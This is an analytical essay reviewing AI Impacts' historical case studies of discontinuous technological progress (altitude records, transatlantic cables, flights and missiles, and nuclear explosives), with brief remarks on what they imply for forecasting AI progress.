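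In a discussion of Korzekwa's patterns, another participant suggested that advanced AI might be more like big ships and buildings than like lasers or nuclear weapons, because it would mostly be scaled-up versions of things that already exist. Korzekwa did not think this was crazy. He wrote that if AI performance tracked the limits of its technology very badly, the first dangerous system might not follow his patterns. He guessed that AI would track those limits better than building height had, because the AI capabilities people worry about are worth much more than a height record. But he was not certain that value was enough, because penicillin was also valuable and had gone unused for a decade.

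## Altitude records from balloons to the first objects in solar orbit

*Historic trends in altitude* (AI Impacts, 2020) collects records of how high people have sent things, from thrown stones to space probes, and finds six jumps since 1783. The last shows a drawback of measuring jumps by how many years ahead of the earlier trend they were. In 1957, some small metal pellets apparently went about 645 times farther from the ground than anything before them, yet they were only 35 years ahead. The Eiffel Tower beat the previous record for structure height by a factor of 1.8 and was thousands of years ahead.

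### What counts as an altitude record

AI Impacts counted any object raised by human technology, including stones thrown by hand, which reach about 25 metres, and debris from gunpowder explosions, even accidental ones. It excluded wreckage carried up by hurricanes and objects tied to birds. It measured height from the launch site, which rules out mountaineers and early fliers who jumped off towers and glided down. A companion study by AI Impacts of the heights reached by people measures from sea level instead, and there mountaineering records replace the early balloon records.

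Strictly speaking, altitude records never jump the way building records do, because a rising object equals the old record before smoothly passing it. To find jumps, one can either measure how much the record rose within a chosen period or credit an object's eventual maximum height to the day of its launch. AI Impacts mostly did the first. It used the maximum height for flights of up to about a day, and took a reading roughly once a year for longer journeys. The researchers admit that this was ad hoc, but it only affects the pellets, the first record-holder to keep moving away from Earth for more than a year.

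| Year | Object | Height | Times the previous record | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1784 | Balloon | 4 km | 1.5 | 1,032 |
| 1803 | Balloon | 7.3 km | 1.8 | 1,693 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | 42.3 km | 2.5 | 227 |
| 1942 | V-2 rocket | 85 km | 2.0 | 120 |
| 1944 | V-2 rocket | 174.6 km | 2.1 | 11 |
| 1957 | Pellets, after one day | 864,000 km | 645 | 35 |

Grace accepted only the Paris Gun and the pellets as robust.

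### Balloons against kites and gunpowder

Altitude records from before the 1780s are hard or impossible to find, so the trend that the first balloons broke is mostly guesswork. The best candidate for the earlier record is an explosion in a gunpowder building in 1280, which AI Impacts estimates threw debris 2.5 km into the air. AI Impacts also could not rule out that ancient kites reached one or two kilometres, because kites are at least two thousand years old, modern ones often fly at 2 km, and modern silk seems to be about as strong as nylon.

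In 1783, balloons carrying people went from 24 metres to 2,700 metres in three and a half months. That was barely higher than guesses of how high debris and kites had already gone, but the 4,000 metres a balloon reached in 1784 was clearly a record. AI Impacts drew its trend from a guess of 200 metres in 200 BC to the 2,700 metres of December 1783, a rise of about 1.26 metres a year. At that rate, another 1,300 metres would have taken more than a thousand years. Even if the true rate was ten times higher, the 1784 record came about a century early.

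The next balloon in the data reached 7,280 metres in 1803. The researchers did not search thoroughly for flights in between, so this jump may be several smaller ones. They argue that this hardly matters, because even if the gain were spread evenly over the two decades, each year would still have seen 85 extra years of progress. That is fair if the trend from before balloons is the right comparison, but by 1803 balloons had existed for twenty years, and a sensible forecaster would have extrapolated from them rather than from kites.

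### The Paris Gun

The German army used the Paris Gun in 1918 to shell Paris from about 75 miles away. Its 106 kg shells climbed to 42.3 km. The previous record in the dataset is about 17 km, set in 1914 by a German naval gun called "Max".

Between the balloon of December 1783 and Max, the record rose by about 14,260 metres in 130 years, or 110 metres a year. The Paris Gun added 25,340 metres, which would have taken 231 years at that rate. It did so within four years of 1914, so it was 227 years ahead of the linear trend. On an exponential trend through the same two points, the record doubles every 49 years, and the gun was about 61 years early.

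Grace's summary gives the record before the Paris Gun as around one mile. This must be a mistake, because the balloon of 1784 had already reached two and a half times that height. The 227-year figure is based on the dataset's figure of 17 km (about ten and a half miles).

The gun was a poor weapon. Its shells carried a small payload, the barrel needed frequent replacement, and the gunners could not aim at anything much smaller than a city. The Germans wanted to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anybody thought it worth building. The shells went that high only in order to go that far. As with the largest ships, the record may reflect what somebody was willing to pay for more than the technology of the day.

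The figure of 42.3 km also depends on a convention. For smaller guns, the researchers often used the height a shell would reach if fired straight up, whether or not anyone had done so. For the Paris Gun, they used the height shells reached on their actual path. Ignoring air resistance, a gun with a range of 130 km could send a shell at least 65 km straight up, so applying the rule for smaller guns to the Paris Gun would have made the jump larger.

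### The weather balloons missing from the data

More seriously, 17 km was probably not the record in 1914. By then meteorologists were regularly sending up sounding balloons, small unmanned balloons that carry instruments and rise until they burst. AI Impacts took its balloon records from a Wikipedia list of flights and was not sure that the list included all unmanned ones. It searched separately for military projectiles and could not think of any other kind of object that might have gone higher.

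*Twenty-Three Miles High*, published in New Zealand's King Country Chronicle in September 1914, says a balloon from the observatory at Pavia, Italy, had recently reached 37,000 metres. It gives the previous best as 30,400 metres, at Huron, South Dakota, in 1910. American records make such heights believable, though a New Zealand newspaper is not an ideal source for a measurement made in Italy. A photograph held by NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, shows the launch of balloons that reached 23,870 metres in July 1913. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Scientific Research Using Balloons in the First Part of the Twentieth Century* describes instruments that the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory sent to heights between 24 and 32 km in 1914.

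Repeating the calculation with these records, and starting each trend from the same 1783 balloon, gives much smaller jumps for the Paris Gun:

| Record before the Paris Gun | Straight line | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Max, 1914 (17 km) | 227 years | 61 years |
| Balloon, 1913 (23.9 km) | 108 years | 29 years |
| Huron balloon, 1910 (30.4 km) | 47 years | 10 years |
| Pavia balloon, by 1914 (37 km) | 16 years | 3 years |

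AI Impacts thought missing data was unlikely to make the gun less than a moderate discontinuity. If the Huron figure is right, the gun is only a moderate discontinuity, and if the Pavia figure is right, it may not be a discontinuity at all. The gun should probably come off the list of ten events with large, robust jumps. The sounding balloons might have caused a large jump when they first appeared, but somebody would have to collect their heights to find out.

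Some of the balloons apparently belonged to weather researchers, so they also contradict AI Impacts' observation that every altitude record between the balloons of the 1800s and the space rockets of the 1950s seemed to be a German military effort.

### Two V-2 flights

In the 1930s, the German army became interested in rockets as a replacement for the Paris Gun, which the Treaty of Versailles had banned. This interest helped lead to the V-2, the ballistic missile that Germany used in the Second World War. A test rocket reached 85 km in 1942, and another, launched vertically in June 1944, reached 174.6 km. According to AI Impacts, one early rocket became the first to reach space, as then defined, because it flew more steeply than its makers intended.

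Each of the two flights roughly doubled the record, but the first counts as 120 years ahead of trend and the second as only 11. Most of the difference comes from the curve used for the trend. For the 1942 flight, the researchers used a straight line from 1783 to the Paris Gun. By 1944 the records were rising so much faster that an exponential starting in 1914 fitted better. If we use an exponential for both, the first flight is 9 years ahead of trend, just short of a discontinuity, and the second is still 11 years ahead. If we use straight lines for both, they are 120 and 36 years ahead.

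Grace rejected both jumps. There were few points to extrapolate from, and the Paris Gun had just made a large jump in the same series, so it was unclear what to expect next. Rockets had probably been improving for some time below the record, and when a fast-improving kind of object overtakes a slower one, the overall record starts to rise faster.

### Pellets from an exploding nose cone

The pellets came from an attempt to make artificial meteors. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astronomer at the California Institute of Technology, wanted to fire bits of metal of known mass through the upper atmosphere and study the air by observing their glow. He used shaped charges, which are explosives with a hollow, usually lined with metal. The explosion squeezes the lining into a jet that can travel at more than 10 km a second.

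Zwicky put some charges on a captured V-2 in December 1946, but they failed to fire. In *The First Shots Into Interplanetary Space* (1958), Zwicky complains that several experts then doubted the idea, and that for ten years he could not get permission to try again. According to Drew Ex Machina's *Fritz Zwicky's Solar Orbiting Pellets* (2017), a US Air Force research directorate sponsored the second attempt, on 16 October 1957, twelve days after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A small research rocket carried three charges, each from a different team. Its tip came off, turned over and fired them at a height of about 85 km.

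Zwicky reported that the fastest pellets left at 15 km a second or more. An object needs 11.2 km a second to escape the Earth's gravity, so a pellet launched at 15 km a second would have √(15² − 11.2²), or about 10 km a second, left after escaping. At that speed it would travel 864,000 km in a day, more than twice the distance to the Moon. The previous record in the dataset was about 1,340 km, set two months earlier by the Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental missile.

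From the V-2 of 1942 to the R-7, the record grew almost 16-fold in 15 years, which is about 20% a year, or a doubling every 3.7 years. At that pace, a 645-fold gain (a little over nine doublings) would have taken 35 years, but hardly any time had passed since the last record.

The jump stays in the same class under other readings of the data. The R-7's height is uncertain, but even if it reached 3,000 km, which AI Impacts took as the upper limit, the pellets were more than 20 years early. AI Impacts also estimated that the pellets reached the far side of the Sun after about a year and a half. If we count that whole distance as reached the day after the launch, the jump is 66 years.

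### Why a 645-fold gain counts for 35 years

The same proportional gain represents fewer years of progress when the trend is steeper. An exponential fitted to the height of structures from 10,000 BC up to the Washington Monument doubles about every 2,300 years, compared with 3.7 years for rockets. If the two gains were swapped, a rocket that went 1.8 times as high as the R-7 would have represented about three years of progress, too little to count as a jump, while a tower 645 times as tall as the Washington Monument would have been nearly 22,000 years early.

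On the rocket trend, a large discontinuity within a day was physically impossible. A century of growth at that rate multiplies the record by about 110 million, so an object launched in October 1957 would have had to travel about 150 billion km in a day, while light covers only 26 billion km in that time.

This probably helps explain why AI Impacts found no later jumps in altitude, although probes went on to leave the solar system. It estimates that even an object ten times as far from the Sun as the Earth is would have been less than ten years ahead of the trend in 1960. A lack of large jumps in a steep trend is therefore weak evidence that nothing startling happened. The same applies to AI, where many records double in months.

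The figure of 35 years depends on the exponential. A straight line from the V-2 to the R-7 rises by 84 km a year and makes the pellets more than 10,000 years early. The exponential is clearly the better choice for a record that had grown almost 16-fold in 15 years, and the researchers gave the straight line no weight. But the 35 years only measure how long the world would have waited if rockets had kept up their pace. Anybody who has to deal with the new object will also want to know how far it is from the old ones, and the factor of 645 is more useful for that.

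Grace notes that the pellets would look less surprising against the trend for liquid-fuelled rockets alone, because that trend was steeper than the one for all objects.

### Did the pellets leave the Earth?

In *Zwicky's Pellets*, the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell (2017) disputed that the pellets were the first objects in solar orbit. AI Impacts later said it had found nobody who disputed this. McDowell relies on a 1961 analysis by Richard McCrosky of the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory, which attributes the two visible trails to the other teams' charges. The metal in those charges did not glow by itself, so it would have shone only on its way down into thicker air. The faster pellets moved at 14.4 km a second, fast enough to escape, but in the wrong direction. Zwicky's own charge apparently did not work.

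Zwicky had written that both jets clearly went upwards, and that a particle a millimetre thick would lose less than 1% of its energy to the air above 85 km. McDowell suspects that the air would have melted the pellets even if they were heading up, but had not done the calculation. Both could be right about the air, because at 15 km a second, 1% of a piece of aluminium's kinetic energy is roughly enough to melt it, and a molten drop could still keep nearly all its speed.

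The main difficulty is the direction. McDowell accepts that McCrosky may have been wrong, and the photographic plates that could settle the question have probably not survived. Still, a published analysis of the tracks seems to be better evidence than Zwicky's magazine article, since he never wrote a scientific paper on the experiment.

Hutchison (2022), in *65 years ago, astronomy's most colorful character made a bold interplanetary claim*, names Luna 1, a Soviet probe launched towards the Moon in January 1959, as the first object to enter solar orbit and stay there. If so, the altitude record still rose from about 1,340 km to solar orbit in under a year and a half. But American Moon probes had reached altitudes in between in 1958, so the rise would consist of several smaller jumps instead of a single 645-fold one.

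## Crossing the Atlantic by cable, aeroplane and missile

Four of the ten events with large, robust jumps set records for speed across the Atlantic: the telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the first non-stop flight in 1919 and the first intercontinental missile in 1957. Telegraphs, aeroplanes and rockets all beat the existing record-holder over short distances years before they could cross an ocean, and that delay explains much of the size of the jumps.

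AI Impacts tracked the average speed at which a 140-character message, a passenger and a military payload could cross the Atlantic. It used speed in knots (one knot is about 1.15 mph) rather than crossing time, so that a longer route would not make a technology seem slower. It counted any system that could have carried one of the three across, even if nobody used it that way. For most of history ships were the fastest way to send all three, so the three series share much of their data. The message series diverged from the others in 1858, and the payload series diverged from the passenger series in 1957.

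### The ships

Steamships got steadily faster. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Crossing the Atlantic*, the Sirius crossed in 18 days and 14 hours in 1838, the Europa in eight days and 23 hours in 1848, and the Lusitania in four days and 20 hours in 1908. For the years from 1841, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* uses the holders of the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular service. The record rose from 11 knots in 1841 to 26 in 1909, or about 0.22 knots a year. AI Impacts considers these data relatively accurate and complete because the records are close together and people seem to have cared about the title.

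Only one liner, the Oregon of 1884, was at least ten years ahead of the trend, and Grace did not consider that jump robust. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* reports that Sempere found no jumps in liners' crossing times between 1833 and 1952.

The evidence from earlier centuries is much worse. By the formula, the biggest jump in passenger speed was Columbus's second voyage in 1493, which averaged 5.8 knots, 1,465 years ahead of the previous trend. That trend was based on an estimate for Viking ships and Columbus's first voyage, when he reached America by accident. For 1493 to 1841, AI Impacts had little data except a database of more than 36,000 slave voyages. It found three record crossings there, all suspiciously fast, and did not look for jumps in those years.

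The table shows the four large jumps. The straight-line figures are AI Impacts' own, and the exponential figures use the same speeds.

| Crossing | Old record (knots) | New record (knots) | Straight line | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable, 1858 | 14 | 455 | 2,085 years | 203 years |
| Cable, 1866 | 455 | 35,000 | 1,335 years | 12 years |
| Non-stop flight, 1919 | 26 | 106 | 351 years | 101 years |
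| R-7 missile, 1957 | 288 | 10,000 | about 500 years | 28 years |

### Two cables

The 1858 cable ran from Ireland to Newfoundland. Queen Victoria used it to send President Buchanan a 98-word greeting, which took about 16 hours. At that rate, a 140-character message, or about 25 words, would take four hours, an effective speed of roughly 455 knots. The record for ships had risen by about three knots in the previous 15 years, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the cable 2,085 years ahead of the trend.

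The cable worked for only a few weeks, and its signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), an engineer tried to fix this by raising the voltage, which destroyed the insulation after about 400 messages.

The public then lost confidence in the scheme, and Cyrus Field, the American businessman who led it, could not raise enough money to try again until 1864. The next cable broke in 1865, after the Great Eastern had laid more than a thousand miles of it. The same ship finished a lasting one on 27 July 1866, and American newspapers greeted it as a marvel (Fessenden, 2018, *The Great Telegraph Breakthrough of 1866*). Grace thinks that Field's persistence may have brought fast communication forward by years, but that it made little difference to the size of either jump.

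The new cable could send 140 characters in about three minutes, 78 times as fast as the first cable. The first cable had been only 32 times as fast as a ship, but the second counts as the smaller jump because the first had already steepened the trend, as with the Golden Gate Bridge. AI Impacts drew the trend as a straight line from the ships of 1841 to the cable of 1858. It rises by 26 knots a year, more than a hundred times as fast as ships had improved. At the rate from before 1858, the second cable would have been about 167,000 years early. On an exponential through the 1841 and 1858 points, speeds double about every three years and the jump shrinks to 12 years.

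None of these figures means much, because a line from a steamship to a telegraph cable is not a real trend. The factor of 78 better describes what the second cable achieved.

### Long messages and short ones

For long messages, the first cable was no improvement over a ship. Grace calculates that a ship was faster for anything above about 1,400 words, provided that the sender had already written it down. The cable took 16 hours to send the Queen's 98-word greeting, and at that rate 1,400 words would take nine and a half days, about as long as a fast ship. Buchanan's reply went faster, at 149 words in ten hours, and at that rate a ship would be faster only above about 3,400 words. A ship could also carry sacks of letters at once, while the cable carried one message at a time.

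Still, short messages could be valuable. Before the 1866 cable, steamships took about ten days to carry cotton prices between New York and Liverpool, according to the American Economic Association's *Smaller world, better prices* (2018), which describes research on the cable by the economist Claudia Steinwender. A price can be sent in a few words, so 140 characters is a reasonable length for judging how much the cables helped traders, even though AI Impacts chose it somewhat arbitrarily.

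Engineers often use a broader measure of telecommunications, the bandwidth-distance product, which multiplies the amount of information a system carries each second by the distance it can carry it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump of more than ten years in this measure between 1840 and 2015. The result depends on fitting past progress to a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. Against ordinary exponential trends, optical fibre was 27 years ahead, although the researchers suspect that most of that gap comes from missing data on intermediate systems. They also warn that the page contains uncorrected errors, which they think probably do not affect the conclusion.

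A cable that reaches halfway across the ocean scores half as much on the bandwidth-distance product as one with the same bandwidth that reaches the whole way, but it scores nothing in the Atlantic record. AI Impacts expected a jump to be more likely in the Atlantic record than in message speed generally, because the Atlantic record leaves out systems that work only on land or over short distances, such as the semaphore telegraph, a chain of signalling towers each within sight of the next.

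### How the threshold works

John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in June 1919. They flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, at an average of 106 knots. The fastest liner had averaged 26 knots. At the previous trend of 0.22 knots a year, ships would have needed about 361 years to gain another 80 knots. Ten years had passed since the last record, so the flight was 351 years ahead of the trend.

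The airspeed record made no such jump that year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds only one jump between 1903 and 1976, when the Fairey Delta 2 set a record in 1956 that was 19 years ahead of the previous trend. Until then, the record had risen by an average of 16 mph a year.

Grace attributes the difference to a range threshold. An aeroplane needed a range of about 1,600 miles to cross the Atlantic in one hop. In 1903 the Wright Flyer could do about 30 mph, or 26 knots, but it flew only hundreds of feet. Over the next 16 years, aeroplanes gradually gained speed and range. They became much faster than ships, but ships kept the Atlantic record until an aeroplane could cross in one flight. The record then rose in a single day to reflect all the speed aeroplanes had gained since 1903.

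Even if the Wright Flyer could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend, too little to count as a jump, because liners reached its speed in 1909. Grace points out that even six years is an overestimate, since it compares the aeroplane's top speed with a liner's average speed over thousands of miles.

Aeroplane speeds rose from 26 knots in 1903 to 106 in 1919, or five knots a year, about 23 times the rate for ships. Each year that aeroplanes were unable to cross the Atlantic therefore added an estimated 23 years, at the ships' rate of progress, to the eventual jump.

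The threshold explains only part of the jump. If aeroplanes had been able to cross from the start and had set one record a year, each record would have represented 23 years of progress for ships. By AI Impacts' rules, the first two would have counted as jumps of about 22 years each, and then a new trend would have begun. The threshold turned this change of pace, with its two moderate jumps, into one very large jump.

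An aeroplane crossing a few weeks earlier shows how much range mattered. The plane crossed in several hops and took more than ten days, over twice as long as the Lusitania, even though its longest hop covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours.

Records for travelling round the world also fit the explanation, because an aeroplane can land and refuel on the way. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere estimates that the first round-the-world record by aeroplane, in 1931, was 11 years early if progress is measured in days saved and about 40 years early if measured by the logarithm of the time, both far below 351 years. The comparison is loose, since Sempere measured time rather than speed and the trend before 1931 was much steeper than the one for ships.

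The cables had to pass the same threshold. Telegraphs on land were already far faster than any ship, and engineers had laid a cable under the English Channel in 1850 and one to Ireland in 1853. But the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had worked out that the delay in a signal grows with the square of the cable's length. He wanted a thicker cable to reduce the delay, but Field's company chose a cheaper, thinner one.

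### Why a missile had to be fast

With a ballistic missile, it is impossible to have the range without the speed. The missile has no power for most of its flight, so it follows the path of a thrown object and must start fast enough to come down on the other side of the ocean. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at the best angle, 45 degrees, travels:

**range = (launch speed)² ÷ g**

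Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. To travel 1,600 miles, or about 2,600 km, the missile must launch at about 5 km a second. At 45 degrees, its horizontal speed is the launch speed divided by √2, or about 3.6 km a second (7,000 knots). Grace gives the same figure. A much slower missile would have fallen into the sea before completing the crossing, so it could not have set a more modest record.

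The Soviet R-7 made its first successful flight in August 1957. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates its average speed at around 10,000 knots, and at least 5,000. A Lockheed Constellation airliner had set the previous record in the data, 288 knots, in 1945. The record had been rising by about 18 knots a year, so the missile was about 500 years ahead of the trend. By Grace's rough calculation, missiles like the R-7 cut the minimum time for sending a weapon between Moscow and New York from 14 hours to 24 minutes.

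The uncertainty about the missile's speed hardly affects the conclusion that it was at least a century ahead of the trend. To be less than a century ahead, it would have had to travel horizontally at less than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 km.

The trend is a bigger problem. AI Impacts measured it from 138 knots in 1937 to 288 in 1945, and if we treat that rise as exponential, the R-7 was only 28 years early. The data also contain no records for the 12 years before the missile, when jet aircraft came into use, but that gap does not inflate the result. If an aeroplane had crossed just before the R-7 flew, at the late 1958 passenger record of 486 knots, the jump would be about 550 years on a straight line and 48 on an exponential.

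Later aircraft speeds fit the straight line better than the exponential. If speeds had followed the exponential, piloted aircraft would have reached 10,000 knots by about 1986. The last passenger record AI Impacts lists is 1,569 knots, set by an SR-71 spy plane in 1974. That is about twice the straight line's prediction for that year, but less than half the exponential's. So the R-7 seems to have been a large jump, though probably one of less than 500 years.

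### Were the jumps predictable?

Grace argues that somebody could plausibly have predicted the missile's jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds, and one can calculate the speed a rocket needs for intercontinental range, so a forecaster could have predicted that the record for delivering weapons would leap once rockets reached that speed. The jump was not inevitable, though, because rockets might have improved no faster than aeroplanes.

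The argument is very strong on the size of the jump. Without air resistance, the V-2 that flew straight up to 174.6 km in 1944 could have gone about twice that distance along the ground, with a horizontal speed of about 2,500 knots, nearly nine times as fast as the record-setting Constellation of 1945. Anyone who knew about the V-2 after the war could have worked out from the formula for range, without needing a trend, that the first missile to cross an ocean would be far faster than any aeroplane.

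It is harder to say whether they could have predicted the date. They would have needed to extrapolate the range of rockets, and Grace does not test what year that would have given. Aeroplanes have the same problem. Sixteen years of progress at the average rate for airspeed records gives about 260 mph by 1919, more than twice Alcock and Brown's average of 122 mph. That average rate includes several decades of later progress, and it cannot be used to predict when an aeroplane would have enough fuel to cross.

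People's actions at the time are better evidence that they saw the jumps coming. The Daily Mail offered a large prize for a transatlantic flight and suspended it during the First World War, and several teams were preparing to compete when peace returned. Field and his partners formed the Atlantic Telegraph Company in 1856 and made their first attempt in 1857. The United States first launched its intercontinental missile, the Atlas, in the same year as the R-7. These people could not be sure when or whether they would succeed, but they were clearly expecting more than another small improvement in ships or aeroplanes.

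Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* and Grace can both be right, though they seem to disagree. Sempere's paper says of round-the-world travel that nobody could have predicted rockets by extrapolating the gains in ship speed. That describes a forecaster who follows the old technology, while Grace describes one who follows the new one. Grace's forecaster has to wait until the new technology exists, and in 1890 nobody could have plotted the range of aeroplanes. Eight years passed between the Channel cable and the first Atlantic one, 16 between the Wright Flyer and the non-stop flight, and 15 between the V-2's flight to 85 km and the R-7.

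Hindsight also makes it look too easy to choose which new technology to watch. We know that the aeroplane overtook the liner, but a forecaster would have had to follow other inventions too, many of which never overtook anything. Grace's claim therefore seems right for people who already knew the new technology well and had reason to take it seriously. For them, a jump of several centuries could be fairly ordinary and expected within a decade or so. The same could be true of AI if systems have to pass some threshold before they become useful.

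### Four events on one ocean

AI Impacts' *Cases of discontinuous technological progress* counts the four Atlantic events separately in its list of ten, but they are not four independent pieces of evidence. AI Impacts measured both the first cable and the aeroplane against the same steamship records, and the second cable against a line that begins with those ships. The passenger and payload series are identical until 1957, so the 1919 flight produced the same jump in both but counts as only one event.

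All four jumps also depend on the width of the Atlantic. If it had been narrow enough for aeroplanes to cross in 1911, halfway between the Wright Flyer's first flight and Alcock and Brown's crossing, they would have crossed at about 66 knots, assuming a gain of five knots a year. The jump would then have been about 180 years instead of 351. A missile would also have needed less speed to cross a narrower ocean. The same technologies would have entered the record sooner and with smaller jumps.

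## Nuclear explosives and high-temperature superconductors

Aeroplanes and rockets had been improving for years before they set records for crossing the Atlantic, so people who followed them had some warning. The remaining two of the ten events with large, robust jumps came soon after discoveries in physics. Chemists and physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the first atomic bombs exploded in 1945. The superconductor that broke the temperature record in 1987 belonged to a class discovered about a year earlier.

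### A bomb 4,500 times as strong as TNT

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by relative effectiveness, the number of kilograms of TNT that would do the same work as one kilogram of the explosive. Gunpowder scores about 0.5, and hexanitrobenzene, the best chemical explosive before 1945, scores a little under 2. That fourfold improvement took more than a thousand years. Fat Man, the plutonium bomb of August 1945, scored about 4,500.

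We can roughly reproduce the size of the jump. If the record rose from 0.5 in the year 800 to 2 in 1942, it doubled about every 570 years. Fat Man was 2,250 times as strong as the best chemical explosive, a gain of just over 11 doublings, or about 6,400 years of progress at that rate. The chemical record was somewhat below 2, so the trend was slower, and AI Impacts estimates the jump at around seven thousand years.

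The trend depends almost entirely on its two end points, but the bomb is a large jump under any reasonable choice of trend. AI Impacts still finds a jump equal to more than three thousand years of progress at the earlier rate when it uses an exponential that leaves out gunpowder. A straight line through the same two points gives more than three million years. The comparison also slightly understates the jump, because AI Impacts used the total weight of Fat Man but only the weight of the explosive filling in a conventional bomb.

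As with the pellets of 1957, the ratio is more informative than the years, and it kept rising. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that by 1960 the best explosive was 5 million times as strong as TNT.

### Why the first bomb was so powerful

Grace lists four features of nuclear weapons that might explain the jump: a new source of energy, a threshold, a very large budget, and late recognition that a bomb was possible.

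Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging electrons, which the electromagnetic force holds in place. Nuclear explosives release energy from the nucleus, where the much stronger nuclear force acts. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) compares the energy in various materials. TNT holds 4.6 megajoules per kilogram, and compressed hydrogen, the best chemical fuel on the list, holds 142. The weakest nuclear entry, tritium, holds about 584,000, with nothing in between, and uranium holds about 80 million. Spending more on chemistry could not have produced a bomb like Fat Man, since even hydrogen holds only 31 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT.

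But this gap doesn't explain why the first bomb was so strong. Uranium holds about 17 million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, and Fat Man released only about one four-thousandth of what nuclear fuel can provide per kilogram of bomb. The first bomb could have been much weaker, perhaps barely better than TNT. Grace compares this with jet-propelled cars. Jengines could make cars much faster than piston engines could, but the first jet cars to beat piston-engine cars were only a little faster, and then they kept improving.

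Grace attributes the difference to critical mass. A nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. With too little material, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. A weak nuclear bomb was therefore "basically out", so the first one that worked had to be powerful.

A reader objected that weak nuclear bombs are possible. A bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium tends to blow itself apart early and yields less than a kiloton, and the American Davy Crockett yielded only ten tons of TNT. Another reader replied that the Davy Crockett is much closer to other nuclear weapons in explosive power per kilogram. Nobody in the exchange knew whether a weak bomb would have been much easier to make in 1945, which is the important question.

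Seven weeks earlier, Grace had attributed very little of the jump to the threshold, pointing out that even if nuclear weapons had gained strength gradually between 1938 and 1945, explosives would still have made about a thousand years of progress every year. I think the two arguments are compatible. The gap in energy made an enormous rise possible within a few years, and the threshold made it happen in one step. Without the threshold, there would probably still have been two jumps of about a thousand years each under AI Impacts' rules before a new trend began.

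The same article warns against confusing this jump with the sudden acceleration of a nuclear chain reaction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has compared AI that improves itself to a nuclear pile, which does little until it reaches critical mass and then reacts much faster than people can add material. That comparison concerns the behaviour of a single pile and has almost nothing to do with the record for explosives, which jumped because people moved from one natural source of energy to another. Grace sees no obvious equivalent of that move in AI.

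The Manhattan Project, which built the bombs, had an unusually large budget of about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Grace puts this at roughly 1% of American GDP in 1943, spread over a few years. If a weapon can't be built small, it makes little sense to spend a little on it each year. The war also made speed valuable. Around half of the money went on enriching uranium by several methods at once, and other countries' later programmes were much cheaper.

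No smaller effort came first, partly because physicists mostly didn't believe a nuclear bomb was possible until about 1939, when it was already worth a huge project. Grace regards the timing, just before the largest war in history, as a coincidence.

The budget and the war probably affected the date of the bomb a lot, but hardly affected the size of the jump. If a smaller project had produced the same bomb twenty years later, the jump would have shrunk by only twenty years out of seven thousand.

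### The price of an explosion

Explosive power per kilogram matters when a bomb has to be flown to its target. Governments also care about cost, and AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. The table gives its estimates of the cost, in 2014 dollars, of explosive power equivalent to one ton of TNT.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
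| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs, 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs, 1946, including development | $111,000 |
| Planned American weapons, 2013 | $400 |

On these figures, an extra atomic bomb cost somewhat more than the same explosive power in TNT. With development included, the nine bombs that the United States had built by the end of its 1946 tests cost about ten times as much as the equivalent TNT. Nuclear explosions later became much cheaper.

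The evidence is very weak. The estimated cost of an extra bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission, just before take-off, if he knew what the bomb cost, and the pilot said about $25 million. The prices of the chemical explosives come from congressional hearings and cover only the material, while the nuclear figures include the rest of the weapon. The 2013 plan may have included refurbished weapons. AI Impacts had no series of earlier prices, so it could not calculate a jump in cost.

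In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, Grace (2015) reached the same conclusion by comparing a $25 million bomb with $21 million of TNT. The article gives the bomb's yield as 200 kilotons, but this must be a typo for 20, since 200 kilotons of TNT would have cost far more than $21 million.

Grace also suspected that including the cost of delivery would change the result. A plane carrying Fat Man's weight in the best chemical explosive would have needed more than 2,000 flights to deliver the same explosive power. If the explosives themselves cost about the same, the total cost of delivering a given explosive power to a target probably fell abruptly.

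Cost is interesting partly because we might expect people to start a project as soon as it becomes worthwhile, which would prevent sudden jumps in cost-effectiveness. The bomb is poor evidence for that idea because, as Grace notes, nobody had considered building one earlier and rejected it as too expensive.

### Was the metric chosen with hindsight?

Korzekwa observed that the first version of a new technology is usually almost useless, and he called the bomb the clearest exception. In the discussion that followed, one critic objected to the whole method, arguing that anyone free to choose the metric and the period can find some measure on which an invention continues an earlier trend, so finding one proves nothing. The same would be true of a sudden AI takeoff, since somebody could later list the successive versions of a self-improving system and point out that each was only modestly better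 than the last.

The critic thought physics was a much better guide. Early in the twentieth century, physicists could have compared the mass of uranium with the masses of the lighter elements it splits into. The difference corresponds to the energy released, so it would have shown roughly how powerful a nuclear weapon could be, which a graph of chemical explosives could not have done.

The critic also pointed out that Little Boy, the Hiroshima bomb, was a crude and inefficient prototype but was still far more powerful than any conventional bomb.

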